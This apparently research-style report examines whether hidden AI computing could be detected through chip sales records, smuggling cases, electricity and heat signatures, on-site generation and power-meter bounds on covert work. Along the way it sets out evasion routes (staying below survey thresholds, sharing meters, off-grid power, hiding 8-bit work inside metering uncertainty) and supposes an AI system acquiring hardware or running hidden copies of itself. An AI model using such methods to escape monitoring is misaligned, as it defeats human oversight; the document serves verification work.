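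There is a physical reason to expect a drop in detection at around this size. Cooling equipment is the main thing that distinguishes a data center from other buildings, and it becomes more ordinary as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the equipment at three sizes with what American commercial buildings already have:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Likely cooling equipment | How common it is on commercial buildings |
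|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 percent of buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | 3 percent of all buildings, with 19 percent of floor space, have central chillers |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor condensers | 43 percent have packaged air conditioning of a similar kind |

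Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, where a row of cooling towers would look out of place. A thousand need only the kind of chiller that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container. The number of sites to check also grows quickly as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

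All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. For a deliberately hidden site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a range of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They based that range on reasoning about each detection method, not on trials in which someone hid a data center and others tried to find it, and they describe the effect of concealment as highly uncertain. Their outer limit for a single hidden cluster is the whole unexplained million. A site of 10,000 would be 0.05 percent of the 20.2 million total, far too small to show up in any estimate of global sales.

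### Wafers, packaging and memory

All three counts depend on the sales total, so unrecorded chips would be missing from all of them. The parts that go into chips provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* covers three: the silicon wafers from which TSMC makes advanced processors, the packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates how much of each the recorded chips used and compares the result with outside estimates of how much suppliers could produce.

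Different AI chips compete for the same memory, so a known supply of memory limits how many of each kind anyone could have made, even if the exact mix is uncertain. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates that making 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips takes as much memory as making about 75,000 of its newer B200s. Cost is another obstacle to secret production. Epoch AI's *FAQ* estimates that four large designers spent roughly $53 billion producing their chips in 2025. Secretly making 5 percent more would have meant hiding over $2.5 billion in orders from a handful of suppliers.

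The check is still loose. It covers only 2024 and 2025 and leaves out Huawei. The supply figures are estimates by industry analysts, so a discrepancy of a few percent could easily be an error. The treaty proposals would put inspectors inside the factories, who could replace these estimates with real counts. But even a perfect count of parts would show only how many chips exist. It would not reveal which chips were diverted after sale, because diverting a chip doesn't change how much memory was used to make it.

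### Smuggled chips

Smuggling to China is the best-documented way that AI chips have become unaccounted for. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world total and a third of China's computing capacity.

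Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. The first starts with chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected cases gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each is likely to sell, which gives about 700,000. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess, based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

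One of the largest cases of unaccounted-for hardware involves Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found servers with about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

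Trade statistics contain a similar gap. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, also found diverted chips in trade records. It considers its tally almost certainly too low, because it examined six months of records and counted only chips named in them.

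Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China in this way. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. Huang said that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that, by his account, Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that the Justice Department is investigating.

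In his testimony, Huang explained that Nvidia sells to computer makers, which build the chips into servers and sell those to cloud companies and data centers. He placed the smuggling further along, with "our customers' customers' customer". Epoch AI's sales figures don't capture these later transfers, because Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to the first buyer. According to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*, Senator Elizabeth Warren reminded Huang of earlier claims that Nvidia tracked every chip. He told the committee that the company would introduce tracking software called Fleet Intelligence.

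Smuggled chips probably make up part of the 4.5 million that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss. Their figure of 1.12 million for China matches the share Epoch AI published before it added smuggled chips to its ownership data, so smuggled chips would have been among the 3.36 million with other owners. The smuggled chips are hidden from American officials, but their buyers know where they are. In known diversion cases, the chips passed through middlemen. An AI system that tried to obtain hardware this way would have to deal with brokers and shell companies, any of which could expose it.

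Estimates of China's total computing capacity still have a wide margin of error. One analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk added up legal shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented foreign computing, and reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who had not seen that result started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and reached 2.8 million. The close agreement depends on an assumption in the second estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this estimate begins with about 558,000 H100-equivalents of necessary hardware and assumes that only 20 percent of the country's chips are in use at any time. The article gives 10 to 30 percent as a reasonable range, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

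### Chips in storage

Most of these methods cannot detect chips that are switched off. A server in a crate gives off no heat for a satellite to detect and needs no cooling equipment. Huang testified that Nvidia first became suspicious of Megaspeed when it refused to let Nvidia staff inspect some servers that were still in their boxes, according to Prothom Alo's *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. An inspector has to open the boxes to tell whether the chips are inside.

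Most idle chips are in transit, in assembly or waiting for a building to be ready, which can take weeks or months. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. That leaves 4 to 8 million sold but not yet running, several times the unexplained million. Someone who wanted to set chips aside could say they were part of this backlog. The sales figures also exclude chips that Nvidia and other sellers have made but not yet sold.

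A secret stockpile would make up a smaller share of the world's AI hardware the longer it sat unused. At the past year's growth rate, a million H100-equivalents would fall from 5 percent of the total to about 2 percent in twelve months. Running even a tenth of them would also take about 100 megawatts of power, as much as a large data center.

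## What electricity and heat reveal about hidden computing

Chips draw power and give off heat while they compute, but not while they sit in storage. Electricity records could therefore expose a hidden data center even if no sales record showed its hardware. But a meter measures only total consumption, so whether a hidden load is noticeable depends on how large that total is and what else contributes to it.

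### National totals

People outside the industry can measure little directly, as *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* illustrates. This Harvard-led study, published by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues in November 2026, estimated that 403 hyperscale data centers, the largest class, used about 82 terawatt-hours of electricity between May 2024 and April 2025, or roughly 1.8 percent of American consumption.

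No meter readings went into that figure, because operators rarely publish them. The researchers took each site's electrical capacity and multiplied it by the hours in a year and by a load factor, the share of capacity that a site uses on average. The sites had an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts, so the central estimate works out as follows:

403 sites × 39.9 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.58 ≈ 82 terawatt-hours

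Nobody outside the companies knows the true load factor. Guidi and colleagues tried values from 0.48 to 0.70, which gave totals from 68 to 99 terawatt-hours. That range equals an average of 3.5 gigawatts. At the working conversion of 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the choice of load factor alone can change the estimate by the electricity use of 3.5 million H100-equivalents.

The study is also incomplete, because the researchers could confirm the details of only 403 of the 675 sites they began with. In Virginia, the included sites used about 15 percent of the electricity sold in the state, according to Grist, whereas Dominion Energy estimated that data centers bought 28 percent of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The two percentages cover different territories and periods, but the gap suggests a substantial undercount. Guidi told CBS News (*Largest data centers in the U.S. use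 as much electricity*) that the number of large sites had more than doubled since the end of the period the study covered.

Estimates for all American data centers differ even more. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate of 176 terawatt-hours for 2023. For 2025, the International Data Center Authority estimated 256 terawatt-hours, according to E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*, while S&P Global Energy's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* forecasts 366. Part of that 110 terawatt-hour difference may come from what each organisation counts as a data center. Averaged over the year, the difference is 12.6 gigawatts, enough to run more than half of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

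Official electricity statistics cannot settle whether hidden computing is taking place, because they do not separate data centers from other customers. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, divides electricity sales into residential, commercial, industrial and transport, and counts data centers as commercial, along with shops and offices.

Even a perfect figure for national electricity use would reveal little about hidden computing. Americans used 4,195 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to EIA figures in Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). One percent of that averages 4.8 gigawatts, enough for nearly 5 million H100-equivalents. The roughly one million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for would need about 0.2 percent of national consumption. EIA expected that consumption to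 grow by 49 terawatt-hours in 2026, more than five times what those chips would use in a year. Nobody could distinguish their electricity use from ordinary growth, so any useful limit on hidden computing has to come from records of individual sites.

### Plans for site-level records

The US government has started to collect such records. In March 2026, EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centers. Senator Warren's office (2026) objected that each company had to report on only one of its sites.

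A much broader survey may follow in 2027. On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed an annual questionnaire for every American data center whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 megawatt. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year and would publish only aggregate results. The notice does not specify whether companies must answer, though EIA had told senators in the spring that it planned a mandatory survey. The public comment period closes on January 26, 2027.

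Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 1, 2026, and sent it to President Trump, according to the White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026). The act mainly concerns infrastructure permits, but it would also have EIA add computing sites to Form 861, its regular survey of the electricity industry, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The same article describes a registry, approved by federal regulators, to which utilities must report customers that draw 50 megawatts or more.

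Utility records would complement the questionnaire. If an operator left a site off its return, the utility supplying that site would still have a record of it. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), a proposal from an American advocacy group, would go further and require separate figures for computing equipment, cooling, training and inference. The split between training and inference would depend on the operator reporting it honestly.

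These surveys could help investigators find a secret data center only by elimination, because its operator would not fill in the form. If a utility has 200 customers with large, steady loads and the surveys identify 60 of them as data centers, investigators have 140 left to explain. But they would need the answers for each site, and EIA proposes to publish only totals.

### What a utility can see

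A utility has better information than the national statistics because it bills each customer separately. Koopmanschap and Barten say it could look for a high load that stays nearly flat day and night, since most commercial buildings use much less power after closing. They also list other customers with the same pattern.

| Constant load | H100-equivalents | Electricity in a year | Customers with similar loads |
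|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 10,000 | 88 gigawatt-hours | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1 megawatt | 1,000 | 8.8 gigawatt-hours | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
| 100 kilowatts | 100 | 0.88 gigawatt-hours | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration, telecoms equipment or round-the-clock work |

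An electric utility will know any customer that draws 10 megawatts. A data center of this size uses as much electricity as 20,000 European households, according to a comparison published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute. A company normally has to ask before drawing that much, because the utility must check that its lines and transformers can carry the load. Someone must therefore give a name, an address and a reason. The reason may be false, but there are few enough customers of this size that an inspector could visit them all.

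A load of 1 megawatt stands out much less. EIA's proposed survey threshold is almost exactly 1 megawatt, so the operator of a thousand H100s could avoid the survey by building slightly smaller. The utility could still compare the load with the size of the building. Guidi and colleagues found that hyperscale sites have an average capacity of about 1,600 watts per square metre of floor. At that density, a megawatt fits into 625 square metres. A hotel or hospital that used as much electricity would be far larger.

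The method largely fails for loads as small as 100 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the United States has millions of mid-size commercial customers, and a load of this size has no external power signature to distinguish it from theirs. A utility has little reason to investigate such a customer who pays the bill.

Searching for flat loads also relies on the hidden chips running around the clock. Demand for inference follows users' working day, so the power use of a site that mostly answers queries could look like an office's. An operator could also imitate an office deliberately by idling the chips at night, but would lose perhaps half their computing time. Sharing another customer's meter would sacrifice less. A hundred kilowatts of computers inside a factory that already draws 5 megawatts would raise its bill by 2 percent, an increase that a busy month could also cause.

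### What happened when cryptocurrency miners hid

Some cryptocurrency miners have concealed computers that use a lot of power, some because their government banned mining and others because they were stealing the electricity. Miners run racks of specialised chips day and night to earn digital coins, and a mine's metered electricity use looks much like that of a small AI data center.

China, once home to most of the world's Bitcoin mining, banned it in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where mining takes place from the internet addresses of miners who pool their work. China's share in these estimates fell to zero in July and August 2021, then returned to about a fifth of the world total in September. The Centre thought many miners had probably kept working through the ban and used foreign proxy servers to hide their location. Bitcoin mining used roughly 10 gigawatts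 worldwide at the time, so China's share would have been about 2 gigawatts, enough to run 2 million H100s.

That is a very large load to survive a ban in a country where the state tightly controls the grid. It is weaker evidence that the authorities could not find the mines, because local officials may have known about some of them and let them continue. Internet addresses can also lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate how much mining remained.

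Illegal cryptocurrency miners in Malaysia hid their electricity use from the national utility, Tenaga Nasional. It identified nearly 14,000 premises and estimated its losses between 2020 and August 2025 at about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion). If that electricity was worth half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the miners took about 9 terawatt-hours, an average of 185 megawatts. The individual sites were small, averaging about 13 kilowatts if every mine ran for the whole period, or 76 kilowatts if each ran for a year. One server with eight H100s could run on 13 kilowatts, and several could run on 76.

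A utility can detect this kind of theft with the balance equation. It meters the electricity entering a neighbourhood, subtracts the normal losses in the wires and the use recorded by customers' meters, and investigates any large remainder. The method works because the stolen electricity passes through the neighbourhood meter but bypasses the customer's. A miner who paid for the electricity would leave no remainder, and the utility would have less reason to look because it would lose no money.

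Cryptocurrency miners in the United States operated openly. By 2024, EIA had identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If they ran continuously, the sites would have used about 2 percent of the country's electricity. EIA invoked emergency powers that year to survey the miners but halted the survey after two mining companies sued, according to the Reuters article *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*. The companies called the survey rushed and invasive. In March 2026, EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, described data centers as a part of the economy "that we don't have a lot of visibility into".

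Hidden AI systems would have some of the miners' advantages. A mining machine works alone, needs only a modest internet connection and loses little work if someone unplugs it. A server that runs a copy of an existing AI model is similar, so thousands of copies could be scattered among ordinary buildings. Large training runs are harder to disperse, and AI chips cost far more than mining machines.

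Hidden AI would be harder to measure than hidden mining in one respect, because there is no public record from which to estimate the total computing power AI systems use. Anyone can estimate the total computing power behind Bitcoin from its public transaction record, so researchers knew roughly how much mining existed and only had to locate it.

### Power generated on site

A data center that generates its own electricity never appears in a utility's sales figures. Developers can also obtain permits for on-site power plants and start building them without approval from utilities or grid operators, according to Fortune (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid power a relatively straightforward way to defeat electricity monitoring at any scale.

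American developers have announced about 100 gigawatts of off-grid gas generation, according to unnamed analysts cited by the Irish Times. The figure may come from the research group Global Energy Monitor. In January, *Betting big on data centers* (Martos, 2026) reported that more than a third of the 252 gigawatts of gas capacity then in development in the United States would power data centers directly. Down To Earth (2026) gives the group's exact count of this data center capacity at the end of 2025 as 97 gigawatts.

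The figure was soon out of date. By August, Martos (2026), in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, counted 189 gigawatts, including plants that are dedicated to data centers but may not share a meter with them. The Environmental Integrity Project, an American watchdog group, found 74 proposed plants with a combined 143 gigawatts. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, counted only data centers that plan to generate their own power on site, and found about 90 gigawatts at 59 sites.

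Very little of this capacity exists yet. Thomas found about 2 gigawatts running at four data centers in mid-2026 and expected about 3 by the end of the year. Elon Musk's xAI had 1,498 megawatts of the total at its two Colossus sites near Memphis, Tennessee. Even so, 2 gigawatts could run about 2 million H100-equivalents, and the utilities' sales figures would not include the electricity they used.

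The four sites are easy to notice, though. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes satellite images showing nearly 60 turbines across xAI's two sites. It also quotes neighbours of a Vantage data center in Virginia, who compare its eight turbines to jet engines. As with backup generators, air-quality permits often list the model and capacity of each turbine. Large turbines have waiting lists of several years, so a manufacturer's order book is another place to look for an unexplained buyer.

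Generating power on site also replaces the electricity record with a fuel record. If a hidden data center needs 10 megawatts and its generators convert 40 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, it has to burn fuel at a rate of 25 megawatts. That takes about 2 million cubic feet of natural gas a day, which would normally arrive through a pipeline with the gas supplier's meter on it. Running on diesel instead would take about 60,000 litres a day, or roughly two tanker trucks. Off-grid power at this scale therefore hides a data center less well than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest, at least where investigators can see the gas supplier's accounts.

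On-site power generation is harder to notice at smaller sites. A load of 100 kilowatts needs only about 600 litres of diesel a day, which a farm or building site might plausibly use. Solar panels with batteries would need no fuel deliveries, though they would take up visible space.

Off-grid plants are also becoming more common. In 2023, a private gas plant beside a windowless building would have seemed unusual to an analyst, but by 2028 there may be dozens. Each one may also receive less public scrutiny. The Irish Times reports that an Ohio law has allowed some plants to win approval in 45 days without a public hearing. An undeclared site could pass as another such project, or an operator could add undeclared computers to a campus with a known power plant.

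### Heat

Computers give off heat whether their electricity comes from a utility, a stolen connection or a generator behind the building. An operator who generates power on site to avoid the electricity meter has more heat to hide. The 10-megawatt site with its own generators would release 25 megawatts of heat, two and a half times as much as the computers alone, because the generators would lose 15 megawatts of the fuel's energy as heat.

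An operator can't stop the heat without stopping the chips, but has some choice about where it goes, and spreading it out makes it harder to detect by measuring temperature. A gigawatt released over one square kilometre is 1,000 watts per square metre, about as intense as noon sunlight on a clear day, and it continues all night. The same gigawatt spread over 1,000 square kilometres is only 1 watt per square metre, and its effect on temperature would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the weather.

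The thermal sensors on the American Landsat satellites distinguish areas about 100 metres across. A site releasing 10 megawatts of heat within one such square would match noon sunlight, at about 1,000 watts per square metre. A 1-megawatt site would add 100 watts per square metre and a 100-kilowatt site only 10, which is less than the difference that a dark roof or a patch of wet ground can make.

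Even a large release of heat may not look hot from above. Cooling towers evaporate water, so much of the heat leaves as moist air only slightly warmer than its surroundings. Removing 10 megawatts entirely by evaporation takes about 350 cubic metres of water a day, which a water company would normally meter. A river can absorb heat without evaporation. Ten megawatts would warm a river carrying 100 cubic metres per second by about 0.02 degrees Celsius, too little to notice, but a gigawatt would warm it by more than 2 degrees.

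Storing the heat might hide a site during a scheduled satellite pass or a short inspection, but not through months of operation. To store one day's heat from a 10-megawatt site, an operator would have to warm about 10,000 cubic metres of water by 20 degrees. That is the volume of four Olympic swimming pools, and each further day would need four more. Underground sites also have to expel their heat, and their cooling machinery vibrates. Koopmanschap and Barten note that seismic sensors can detect this vibration, but only if someone places them near a site already under suspicion.

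The best-known use of heat as evidence concerned xAI's generators in Memphis. In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group opposed to the plant, commissioned aerial photographs that showed 35 gas turbines at the site. The company had applied for a permit for 15, and the city's mayor had said publicly that only 15 were running. Aerial thermal images then showed 33 of the turbines giving off substantial heat.

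Ordinary photographs could show how many turbines xAI had, but only the thermal images showed how many were running. Thermal imaging could also help distinguish a working data center from one still waiting for its chips. However, the group already knew which site to photograph, and turbine exhaust is far hotter than the air leaving a computer hall. The case is therefore good evidence that thermal images can disprove a false claim about a known site, but much weaker evidence that a thermal search could find an unknown one.

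Heat can also be used to check declared electricity. If a building receives 2 megawatts from the utility and steadily gives off 5 megawatts of heat, the other 3 must come from a stolen connection, an undeclared generator or some other source of energy. Estimates made from a distance, like Epoch AI's, can easily be 40 percent off, so an auditor who wants a tighter limit needs instruments inside the building.

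## How much hidden work a metered data center can hold

Suppose an auditor has those instruments. The data center is at a known address, every chip matches the inventory, and a meter that the operator cannot tamper with records all the power the chips draw. Whether such a meter would stay trustworthy is a separate problem. Any hidden work would then have to run on the declared chips, alongside the declared work. The auditor would know how much energy the chips used and would need to work out how much computing they did with it.

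### Why energy does not fix the amount of computation

Researchers count computation in operations, each a single multiplication or addition. An operation on a modern AI chip takes about a picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) of energy, but the amount varies a great deal. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured it for 60 variations of the same kind of matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25.

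Most of that spread comes from the number format. A chip can represent each number with 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers need less circuitry. Changing the format alone altered the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5.

The data matter too, because a transistor uses energy mainly when it switches. Multiplying numbers whose bits keep changing switches many more transistors than multiplying zeros, and this made a difference of up to 1.88 times. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier A100 experiment, where a multiplication drew 67 percent more power with random numbers than with fixed ones, even though it ran about 4 percent slower.

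Fetching numbers from more distant memory also uses energy. In these tests it added only 4 percent, because the chip did a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetched. Kimpson and colleagues expect a larger effect in work that relies more on memory. Finally, the energy per operation rises with the square of the supply voltage, which the chip adjusts as its clock speed changes. The researchers could not control the A100's clock speed, so they did not measure this effect, but they estimate it at a factor of about 1.5.

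Idle chips also draw power, so a GPU at 10 percent utilization uses well over 10 percent of its peak power, according to *Energy Calculus* (2026). An auditor therefore cannot simply read utilization off the meter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the utilization of AI chips between below 1 percent and about 90 percent, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it, and concludes that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside measurements.

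### Deriving the hidden-compute bound

Kimpson and colleagues derive the hidden-compute bound (the most undeclared computation that a measurement cannot rule out) for a power meter, starting from a simple relation:

P = e × F + P₀

P is the chip's power in watts, e is the energy per operation and F is the number of operations per second. P₀ is the overhead power, which goes to leakage, cooling and anything else besides computing. The auditor could solve for F if e and P₀ had fixed, known values. But they vary, so a chip doing a few high-energy operations can draw as much power as one doing many low-energy ones.

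Now suppose the operator declares an average of D operations per second and secretly runs another H. The auditor knows that a declared operation takes between e₁ and e₂, and that the overhead lies between some lowest value L and L + R. An honest operator could draw as much as e₂D + L + R, so only a reading above that is suspicious. If the declared work and the overhead really take as little as possible, e₁D + L, everything up to the suspicious level is available for hidden work. When each hidden operation costs at least e₃, this gives an energy limit:

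H ≤ [(e₂ − e₁) × D + R] ÷ e₃

The energy limit rises with the amount of declared work, because a busier chip uses more energy that the auditor cannot pin down.

Hidden work also needs machine time. If M is the most declared operations the chip could perform in a second, the declared work takes up at least D ÷ M of its time. If N is the most hidden operations it could perform in a second, the time limit is:

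H ≤ (1 − D ÷ M) × N

This limit falls as declared work increases, reaching zero when the chip is fully occupied. Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the smaller one applies. Dividing the smaller limit by M gives the bound as a fraction of the chip's declared capacity. The operator decides how busy to keep the chip, so a cautious auditor has to report the worst case, which occurs where the two limits are equal.

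The derivation assumes that the declared work ran. A power meter cannot confirm this, so the auditor would need another check, such as re-running samples of the work.

### The A100 case

Kimpson and colleagues apply the formula to an A100 whose declared work uses 16-bit numbers. They assume that the auditor can verify the format, which removes the largest source of uncertainty. The remaining inputs are:

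| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per declared operation | 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules | 16-bit multiplications with different data and memory use |
| Energy per hidden operation | at least 0.51 picojoules | Extra energy when the researchers added 8-bit work to a fixed 16-bit job |
| Range of overhead | 41.2 watts | Readings of an idle chip in five different states, widened by 5 percent for meter error |
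| Peak rate, 16-bit | 312 trillion operations per second | Nvidia's specification |
| Peak rate, 8-bit | 624 trillion operations per second | Nvidia's specification |

The worst case comes at 42 percent utilization, or 131 trillion declared operations per second. A trillion operations per second at one picojoule each draws one watt, so the uncertainty in the power used by declared work is (2.19 − 1.10) × 131, or about 143 watts. Adding the 41 watts of overhead gives 184 watts that the auditor cannot assign. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, that is enough for about 361 trillion hidden operations per second. The time limit gives almost the same answer, since 58 percent of 624 trillion is 362 trillion. The bound is therefore 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak.

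The fraction of a chip's declared capacity available for hidden work can exceed 1 because that capacity counts 16-bit operations, and the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast. In the 58 percent of its time that remains, the chip can perform 8-bit operations equal in number to 116 percent of its declared capacity. If the hidden work also has to use 16-bit numbers, the bound falls to 0.66.

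There is less room for hidden work at other levels of utilization. By the same formula, hidden work could use about 0.47 of a chip's capacity when the chip is 10 percent busy with declared work, because little of its energy use is uncertain, and 0.2 when it is 90 percent busy, because little time is left. An auditor might therefore prefer data centers to run close to full, but this is hard to do when demand for inference rises and falls over the day.

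The bound is deliberately pessimistic. It sets every uncertain quantity to the value that best suits the operator, and a real chip may not be able to reach all of those values at once. It also uses Nvidia's published peak speeds. With the highest speeds the researchers achieved, the bound would be 0.91.

To test how much of this room can actually be used, they built pairs of ten-second runs on a second A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work, and one also did hidden work without using enough extra energy to raise an alarm. The most they could hide was 0.41 of the chip's declared capacity, at 21.6 percent utilization, where the formula allows 0.72. The worst case for such a meter therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

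Both ends of that range are probably too high an estimate of how much useful work could go unnoticed. The figure of 0.51 picojoules is for multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing, and the hidden operations in the paired runs used only slightly more, at 0.54 picojoules each. When Kimpson and colleagues ran a piece of a real language model in 8-bit form on real text, the extra energy was at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. At that rate, the energy behind the 0.41 would have powered only about 0.09 of the chip's capacity, and the 184 watts in the worked case would power about 0.23.

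Even 0.09 is large compared with the smallest amount of extra hardware an energy balance can reveal. In the hypothetical data center with 100,000 chips, an auditor who knew how much energy the declared chips should use would take an unexplained load seriously once it could power about 1,400 H100s. If every declared chip had room for another 9 percent of hidden work, the site could hide as much work as 9,000 chips can do, with no unexplained energy use.

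### What further checks add

An auditor with only a meter and a check on the number format is in a weak position, but other evidence can narrow the ranges in the formula. Kimpson and colleagues work through a series of additions, each of which keeps the earlier ones in place:

| What the auditor can do or assume | Bound |
|---|---|
| Read the meter and verify the number format | 1.16 |
| Re-run the declared work to measure its energy, with the clock speed and memory use known | 0.34 |
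| Assume that hidden work costs at least as much as the tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| Exclude overhead readings from a chip that has not been running | 0.059 |

Re-running the work helps because it replaces the wide range for declared operations with a measured value. Some error remains because chips differ slightly in how much energy they use. Four A100s of the same model agreed to within 2 or 3 percent, and the researchers allow 0.05 picojoules per operation for the difference between the auditor's chips and the operator's. The researchers suggest the error might be 0.2 picojoules if the auditor had to use another manufacturer's hardware. That would raise the second figure in the table from 0.34 to about 0.54.

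The condition about clock speed is harder to meet. The auditor measures the work at one speed, and if the operator's chip ran at another, its voltage and energy use would differ. Unless the auditor knows the operator's clock speed, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1, hardly better than before. The chip could report its own speed, the site could fix it by policy, or an antenna might pick it up from the chip's radio emissions. According to Kimpson and colleagues, nobody can yet deploy any of these methods in a way an auditor could trust.

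The next reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, depends on an assumption about what someone would want to hide. The researchers tested only two configurations of one language model's layers, and they do not claim that their result holds for all useful computation. The assumption that hidden work uses 16-bit numbers also depends on what is being hidden. It is reasonable for someone secretly training a frontier model, because 8-bit numbers are poorly suited to training, but an AI system running extra copies of an existing model could use them.

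About 70 percent of the remaining bound of 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead. A trusted direct reading of the overhead would halve the bound to 0.030. If the result for one chip carried over to the hypothetical site's 100,000 chips, the two bounds would correspond to the capacity of roughly 5,900 and 3,000 chips.

The formula may not carry over to a whole data center. All the measurements come from one model of chip in one computing cluster. Kimpson and colleagues do not offer a version for a whole facility, because an operator could spread declared work unevenly across chips, and the room for hidden work depends on how it is spread. The theory assumes a perfect meter, but the researchers read the energy from a counter built into the chip, and Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for it. A meter outside the chip would have its own error and also measure cooling and power-conversion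 losses, which would make the overhead less certain. The clock speed barely changed during the tests, so an operator free to vary it might have more room for hidden work than the figures suggest.

An audit in chip-hours has a similar weakness. One version in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares the hours each chip was active with the hours the declared work would need if it ran efficiently, so the result depends on how efficient the auditor thinks the work could be. Suppose the auditor expects chips to reach 50 percent of their theoretical peak and an honest operator manages only 40. The declared work would then cover 80 percent of the active hours, and the operator would have to account for the rest. If the auditor expects 40 percent and the operator secretly achieves 50, the operator can use a fifth of the active hours for hidden work without failing the audit.

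### Recognising training from its rhythm

A meter records how power rises and falls from moment to moment, as well as the total energy used. These changes can show what kind of work is running, and in particular whether the chips are training a model.

Training on many chips repeats a cycle that takes about a second. The chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at roughly 30 percent lower power. Because all the chips do this together, the whole building's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. Inference doesn't produce this pattern, since users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

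Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether an auditor could find this rhythm in simulated readings from a facility's meter. The rhythm is hard to detect because it drifts. Each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes, so an overheated processor or a congested cable changes the pace of the whole run. A test that looked for a steady rhythm caught 98 percent of runs with no drift, but only 59 percent of runs with slight drift.

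The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency in each piece. It then looks for the strongest oscillation whose frequency changes only gradually from one piece to the next. When the operator was not hiding anything, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings that contained no large training run. The meter only needs to take two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

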